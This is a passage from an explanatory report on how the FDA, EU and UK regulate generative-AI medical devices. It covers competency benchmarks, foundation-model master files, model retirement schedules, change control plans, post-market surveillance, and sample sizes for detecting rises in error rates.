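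The FDA has not decided how many cases a manufacturer would need. If a shadow deployment covers 300 patients with no dangerous errors, the true rate could still plausibly be about 1 per cent. To show that the rate is probably no higher than 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer would need roughly 3,000 patients without such an error. A busy emergency department could see that many patients fairly quickly, but experts would have to review the outcomes.

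### Choosing a clinician for comparison

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so a test also needs a standard for judging answers. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports two possibilities from the FDA: a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice".

The choice of benchmark could decide whether a product passes. If an expert panel would rank 95 of 100 patients appropriately and a typical triage nurse 80, a model that ranks 85 appropriately does better than the nurse but much worse than the panel. The average also does not show which patients the model gets wrong. A model that misranks a few people with sprained ankles is safer than one that misranks the same number with sepsis.

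The FDA also asks whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists, and whether to measure the device alone or together with its user. For most hospital tools, measuring both together is more informative, because a clinician can ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

A model could also be compared with the care a patient would otherwise receive, which might be a delayed specialist review or no care at all. This comparison could justify using a less accurate model in a remote clinic without doctors, but a city hospital with experienced triage nurses could not rely on the same result.

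### Confidential files about the underlying model

The FDA suggests that model developers could give information directly to the agency in a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", to fill gaps in what device makers know about the models they build on. The agency already has a master file programme for confidential information about components and materials.

In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the FDA's files for drug ingredients. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to a drug manufacturer. It can instead give the recipe to the FDA, which can consult it when reviewing a drug that uses the capsule.

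For a language model, the file could describe the architecture, the source of the training data, known failures, results on health benchmarks and performance in different groups of patients. It could also cover the developer's safety filters, its commitments about updates and whether logs are available. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application without reading it. Several companies could use the same file, and FDA reviewers would work from consistent information.

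The file would not authorise the model for medical use. As Hall Render explains, each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A developer would do the work and reveal trade secrets to a regulator without receiving clearance. A promise to announce updates could also restrict how it runs a model whose customers are mostly outside medicine. Disclosure may also raise a legal concern, because the FDA can consider a company's knowledge when it determines intended use, and a file describing medical uses and failures would be hard to reconcile with terms of service that deny any medical purpose.

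Innolitics thinks developers could use this kind of disclosure to attract device makers. A file could also save a developer from answering the same questions for each customer. These benefits matter to a company that wants medical business but much less to one that prefers not to deal with device law, so a voluntary scheme may leave the FDA with the least information about the models whose developers most want to avoid medical responsibility.

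### The public comments

The paper received more than 500 comments, and RAPS described their advice as widely varied. There appears to be no published count of the comments by position, but commenters clearly disagreed on several points.

The Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to Targeted News Service. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, wants more of the evidence to be collected after sale instead of before, a change the FDA is considering. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Other provider groups focused on holding developers responsible for failures.

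The Chamber supports rigorous evaluation but dislikes the word "competency" because it might imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It wants manufacturers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs more urgent care, and to report where the device is unreliable. The FDA's proposal is similar in that the agency would also test each device for its intended use. But the Chamber's wording is safer, because a hospital manager who reads that a model is "clinically competent" could easily assume that the result covers untested tasks.

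Some people outside the industry want the FDA to go further than the paper does. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need greater oversight whether or not companies market them for health. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and warned that if the FDA doesn't lead, companies could face inconsistent rules or a hurried response to bad actors.

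### Doubts about legal authority and benchmarks

In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. A device that performs a doctor's duties does not fit clearly into either system. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over such devices and fear confusion among regulators.

In partial reply, Lenz says the proposals for design and testing before sale appear to fit existing processes, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for steps device makers already know. Some of the controls after sale may need new legal powers. This view seems right for a product whose maker accepts that it is a device. An examination that authorised a model to practise medicine generally would be a much larger departure from current law.

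The FDA recognises three problems with public benchmarks. A language model may have seen the questions and answers during training (contamination), in which case its score would partly measure memory. Many models may score so highly that the benchmark no longer separates them (saturation). A benchmark may also fail to represent the patients who will use the device.

The FDA is considering having qualified independent organisations keep test sets secret and run the examinations. This would make it less likely that a model had memorised the test, but the organisations would need fresh cases and strict control over who saw the questions. Even a secret test can become less useful if manufacturers repeatedly adjust their products to improve their scores on it.

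Lenz also points out that the FDA has not explained how manufacturers should set the requirements that determine their pass marks. A company could set its pass mark before testing, as the FDA wants, and still set it too low. For example, 95 per cent accuracy might be adequate for explaining a routine test but too low for recognising meningitis.

### Where the risk scale leaves device law

Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence it would expect for each part of the risk scale, or how the scale relates to device classes I, II and III. A manufacturer can estimate that its emergency ranking is high-risk but still not know whether it needs 510(k) clearance or premarket approval.

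The lack of a link between the scale and the device classes may be deliberate. The Chamber argues that the scale should guide testing and risk controls, but not become a new classification system without a change in the law. Whether a new device has a predicate, for instance, depends on what the FDA has already cleared, not on how independently the device acts. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around a category instead of reducing the danger. This addresses the complaint about classes, but manufacturers would still need to know how much evidence is enough.

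Deciding which products to test is harder. The FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative tools now used in health care may fall outside its device oversight, and Covington points out that the FDA's paper does not specify which ones. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's ideas overlap with the decision-support exemption, especially on whether a user can independently evaluate an output. But the FDA's paper does not change the exemption, and the two frameworks do not match precisely.

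The imaginary hospital's list of possible diagnoses could therefore pose a serious risk on the FDA's scale and still qualify for the exemption. If it did qualify, device law would not require anyone to run the benchmarks or confirm the results in patients.

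## Monitoring a tool whose underlying model changes

The FDA's proposed tests would cover a device with one version of its language model, and the model's supplier decides how long that version stays available. Suppose a company uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to build a tool that ranks emergency patients, and sells the tool as a medical device in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain. On 30 September 2026, the company learns that the model will become unavailable in two months.

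The tool is imaginary, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* does list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the recommended replacement. Requests to a retired model fail, so the tool would have stopped working that day unless the company had moved it to another model.

### How long a model version lasts

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, so the tool's manufacturer should have expected the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, while an EU device certificate can run for five years. At that rate, a tool would go through about four model changes under one certificate.

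OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. But it gave only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, for several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, shut down on the same date as the original model, so a manufacturer that had adapted GPT-4o to triage notes would lose that work too.

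A model's retirement date can also depend on who hosts it. An AI-written answer on a support forum run by Microsoft (2026) gave 5 February 2027 as the retirement date for GPT-5 on Microsoft's platform, eight weeks after OpenAI's date. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, normally emails customers 14 days before it removes a model, though it may adjust this notice period for Anthropic and OpenAI models.

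Model names can cause confusion. Suppliers often offer a dated version, which should stay the same, and an undated name, which they can point to a newer version. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer using a dated version of GPT-5 mini in production asked whether the undated name would still work after the dated version was shut down. OpenAI's list shows that both will be shut down.

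Suppliers also change which settings developers can adjust. Developers often lower a setting called temperature to make a model's answers more consistent. Anthropic's newer models reject any value except the default, and the October 2026 version of its programming interface removed the setting. A manufacturer that had specified a low temperature in its technical file would have to revise the file and repeat the tests that relied on that setting. According to Hall Render, the supplier's model can also influence what a device refuses to do and how it formats its output. If a new version lists patients from least to most urgent, software that expects the most urgent first might display a correct ranking upside down.

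### What the manufacturer must do after sale

Suppose the company switches to the new model in time. A week later, a nurse complains that the tool placed a man with crushing chest pain eleventh in the queue.

Under EU law, the company must record and investigate the complaint. It then decides whether this was a serious incident, which includes a malfunction that led, or might have led, directly or indirectly to death or a serious decline in health. The man's delayed treatment would probably qualify even if he recovered. The company must report a serious incident to the national authority. If it corrects the fault in devices already in use, it must also tell the hospitals.

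The company has to report less serious incidents only if they form a trend, meaning a statistically significant rise in their frequency or severity that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. For example, nurses might report more cases of patients being ranked a few places too low. The company has to choose in advance how it will measure the rise. It also summarises its complaints, incidents, sales and corrections in a periodic safety update report, which it updates every year for a class IIb device.

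Similar surveillance regulations took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They also apply to class I devices such as TORTUS, though the makers of those devices write a simpler report.

In the United States, the company must also handle complaints and report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, along with any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Within 10 working days, hospitals must report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

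| Manufacturer's duty | European Union and Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 30 days |
| Report a death or unexpected serious decline | Within 10 days | Within 30 days |
| Report a serious threat to public health | Within 2 days | Within 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Report trends in minor incidents | Yes | No general duty |
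| Write periodic safety reports | Yearly for classes IIb and III; every two years for IIa | Not normally for 510(k) devices |

None of these duties requires the company to review a sample of the tool's ordinary outputs. EU and British law expect a manufacturer to collect data actively but let it set the method in its surveillance plan. Lenz points out that under US quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device may drift without any discrete change.

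### When a new model needs a new review

A US manufacturer must obtain a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Replacing the model that produces the emergency ranking is almost certainly such a change. The manufacturer would have to test the replacement before applying for clearance, and the FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, which is longer than Anthropic's notice period. Even OpenAI's three months' notice would have left only a week for testing.

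A change control plan can avoid this delay. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets the tests and pass marks for each, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as the intended use stays the same. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) therefore advises companies to start writing the plan while designing the product.

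A plan can probably cover a replacement that the supplier forces on the manufacturer, if the manufacturer still controls when the device switches. For the emergency ranking, the plan might work as follows:

1. The supplier announces that it will retire the current version.
2. The company runs the old and new versions on the same set of triage notes, including cases that neither model's developer has seen.
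3. Independent nurses and doctors judge the rankings against pass marks that the FDA has already accepted.
4. If the new version passes, the company switches and watches the first weeks closely. If it fails, the company tries another model or applies for a new clearance.

The company has to describe the change before the replacement exists, and "a later version from the same supplier" may be too vague for the FDA, which has normally wanted specific modifications. The agency has not settled this. Digital Health Insights lists among its August 2026 questions what should happen when a manufacturer cannot fully specify future changes during testing. A plan also can't keep the old model running, so if every replacement fails, the company has to withdraw the tool on the retirement date.

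With an unannounced update, patients would receive the new model's output before anyone had tested it. A change control plan cannot usefully authorise such an update, and can only require the company to detect it and suspend the tool until the tests are complete.

Arnold & Porter reports that, for changes in general, the FDA is considering options that range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect. A record would suit a model that only turns a spoken blood glucose reading into a number, if fixed tests can check the result exactly, but it would be too weak for a model that decides who sees a doctor first.

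In the EU, the manufacturer has to tell its notified body about a substantial change and may need approval before making it. The manufacturer of a class I device decides alone. The AI Act has a provision somewhat like the American plan. If the notified body assessed planned changes to a learning system at the outset, those changes do not count as substantial modifications. The provision mainly concerns systems that continue to learn after sale, so it may not cover a supplier's replacement model.

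### What adverse event and recall data show

Three published analyses of FDA data suggest that the reporting system works poorly for AI devices. Most of these devices process images or measurements and give fairly predictable outputs, so their errors should be easier to recognise than a language model's.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's adverse event database for AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports, nearly all of which concerned a handful of products. Most devices therefore had no reports. Some of them may have been very safe, but there is no way to tell from the database which devices were safe and which had errors that nobody noticed.

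The reports often lack detail. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley and colleagues, 2024) classes 108 of 429 reports on AI devices (25 per cent) as possibly involving the AI, and another 148 (34 per cent) as containing too little information to tell.

Recalls provide a partial check because a company may find a fault through its own testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was wrong diagnoses or measurements. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Early recalls could mean that companies monitor new products closely, but they also mean that the review before sale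 missed those faults.

MiRa Jacobs, an FDA digital health official, said the agency had not had enough time to monitor AI devices after authorisation, according to Medtech Insight's *Postmarket Surveillance Continues To Challenge AI/ML Device Regulators*. The article is undated, and the number of devices has since grown.

### Why wrong answers go unreported

When a language model ranks a patient too low, the screen still shows a tidy list, so the error is harder to notice than a broken infusion pump, which sounds an alarm or stops delivering the drug. A nurse would have to know the right order to see the mistake, and would then not need the tool.

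A nurse who notices the error will usually move the patient up the queue and carry on. The patient comes to no harm, so the hospital has no legal duty to report anything, and writing a complaint takes much longer than correcting the error. Stanford's clinicians seldom rated their record tool's answers, although a rating takes far less effort than an incident report.

If the patient is harmed, the cause may be hard to establish. Staff might blame a crowded department, an incomplete note or their own judgement. It may also be unclear whether the device malfunctioned. A tool labelled as 95 per cent accurate is performing as described when it gets one patient in 20 wrong, so no single error proves a fault. A fault would show up in the error rate across many patients, which no individual nurse can see.

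The American Hospital Association complained in December 2025 that the reporting form had categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI. It suggested adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the hospital's patients. These fields would make reports more useful, but someone would still have to notice an error and decide to report it.

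The manufacturer of a product outside device law has no duty to report problems with it. Staff could still send the FDA a voluntary report, but it would not fit a system organised around registered devices. A hospital that searched the FDA's database for a general-purpose chatbot would therefore learn almost nothing about the chatbot's safety, even if many patients had followed its bad advice.

### How many outputs a company must review

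Since individual reports reveal so little, a company that wants to know whether a new model is worse has to draw a sample of outputs and have experts check them. Suppose the old model made a harmful error in 2 per cent of rankings and the company wants to detect a rise to 4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the "power") of detecting a real rise of that size. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of outputs, n, that reviewers must check for each version:

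n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.04 and p̄ is their average, 0.03. The figures 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level, tested in both directions, and 80 per cent power. The result is:

n = (0.473 + 0.203)² ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,141

The company would need 1,141 reviewed outputs from each version, or 2,282 in total. If the old model retires in 60 days, reviewers would have to check about 38 outputs a day. Detecting smaller or rarer changes would require far larger samples.

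| Rise in harmful errors | Outputs per version | Review time per version at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,141 | 190 hours |
| 2% to 3% | About 3,800 | 640 hours |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | About 11,700 | 1,960 hours |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | About 117,700 | 19,600 hours |

If an error is ten times rarer, the company needs about ten times as many outputs to detect a doubling in its rate. Random sampling is therefore practical for common mistakes, such as ranking a patient several places too low, but not for a fatal error that happens once in 5,000 rankings. The formula also assumes that reviewers always recognise a harmful error and that both versions are used on similar patients. If the new model is introduced at the start of the flu season, a higher error rate may be partly due to the season.

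Running both versions on the same notes keeps differences between patients from affecting the comparison. It also usually reduces the sample needed, because reviewers can concentrate on the cases where the rankings differ. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before they switch. Customers have to do this before the old model is retired, because afterwards they can compare the new model only with saved outputs.

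### Ways to detect and control changes

The simplest safeguard is to use a dated version of the model under a contract that forbids the supplier to change it without notice. Covington notes that the FDA has asked about contracts and technical controls for detecting suppliers' updates. A large manufacturer might negotiate a longer overlap between versions, and OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A manufacturer could also choose a model whose weights it can download and run on its own servers indefinitely, but that model may be less capable, and the manufacturer would have to maintain it.

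A tool's performance can change even if the hospital keeps using the same version. The hospital may introduce a new template for triage notes, or a new infection may bring in patients unlike those in the original tests. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the FDA's paper therefore suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original benchmarks against fixed thresholds, having clinicians periodically review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for a decline in performance as patients, data or parts of the model change.

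Repeated benchmarking is the cheapest way to monitor a tool whose underlying model may change. Innolitics proposed running a fixed test every night to detect when a supplier changes a model without warning, and asked the FDA in 2024 whether that would be enough. A nightly test can reveal a change quickly because the company already knows how the old version answered each case. The company has to allow for the ordinary variation between a model's answers to the same text, and the test cannot reveal problems with patients unlike those it includes.

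Clinicians can find such problems by reviewing real cases. A random sample lets them estimate the error rate, but they spend most of their time on correct rankings. The company could also review every patient who went to intensive care within a day of being ranked in the lower half of the queue. This would find dangerous errors faster but would not show how common they are. The hospital holds the data on those patients' outcomes, so the company needs an agreement to obtain it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) warns that such data sharing raises questions of patient consent and privacy law. It also gives an example that combines automated alerts with periodic review by radiologists.

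Automated review can check far more outputs, and the FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. This software also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of harmful errors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound rankings. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, it flags 6.7 per cent of outputs, and nearly three-quarters of those flags are false alarms. If the true rate doubles, it flags 8.4 per cent. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 3,800 outputs per version instead of 1,141, which software can still review easily.

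A more serious problem is that the supervisor may miss the same errors as the device, particularly if both use similar models. The supervisor's model will also be retired one day, and a change in the number of flags could then come from the supervisor rather than the device. Innolitics proposes that engineers and radiologists audit the automated judge, with a second model as a further check. Without the human audit, the company would not know the supervisor's error rates.

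The FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies should divide this work. Hospitals and industry groups already disagree about the answer.

### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before sale

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA considers whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring after sale. Innolitics has argued for this tradeoff since 2024 and calls it the most important idea in the paper.

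Supporters of monitoring reasonably argue that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and that the supplier may retire that version soon afterwards. Monitoring covers the version patients encounter and can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics adds that the cost of studies before sale can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can be paid for out of revenue. Innolitics is a consultancy to device makers and would benefit from a faster route to market, but that does not make the point about outdated versions wrong.

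A manufacturer that wants to add new uses for the same AI technology generally has to file several 510(k) applications. The American Hospital Association supports a limited exchange, suggesting that the manufacturer could file fewer applications if it had a detailed monitoring plan and met additional special controls. This would not apply to exempt decision-support tools.

Critics doubt the monitoring would be strong enough. Owens, the New York University ethicist, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be" and that suppliers do not always keep their products working well. In the same article, Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expected the FDA to rely heavily on companies to provide updates. A company would then be responsible for finding the evidence that might force it to withdraw its own product. The adverse event studies support these doubts,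 because the reporting system receives no reports about most AI devices and is therefore a poor substitute for a trial.

Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun. If the company in the example had skipped the comparison before the switch and reviewed 1,141 live rankings instead, a new model with a 4 per cent error rate would already have made about 46 harmful errors in that sample, compared with 23 for the old model. It would have made many more in the rankings that nobody reviewed. The company would still have a one in five chance of missing the increase.

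The FDA has been able to make this exchange for years. Lenz notes that the agency's guidance on premarket approval and De Novo classification already allows data collected after sale to resolve some remaining questions about effectiveness. But in the experience of Lenz's firm, the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to make the exchange. This is understandable, because withdrawing a product that hospitals depend on is harder than refusing to authorise it.

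Accepting a smaller study in exchange for monitoring is more reasonable for some tools than for others. If a device suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy, an error usually does little harm, and the patient can see whether the rash improves. The FDA could accept a smaller study for that device if the company had to publish its monitoring results and suspend the device when errors passed a fixed threshold. An error in the emergency ranking can kill someone before any reviewer sees it. For that tool, the company should compare each new model with the old one before the switch, then monitor for errors the comparison missed.
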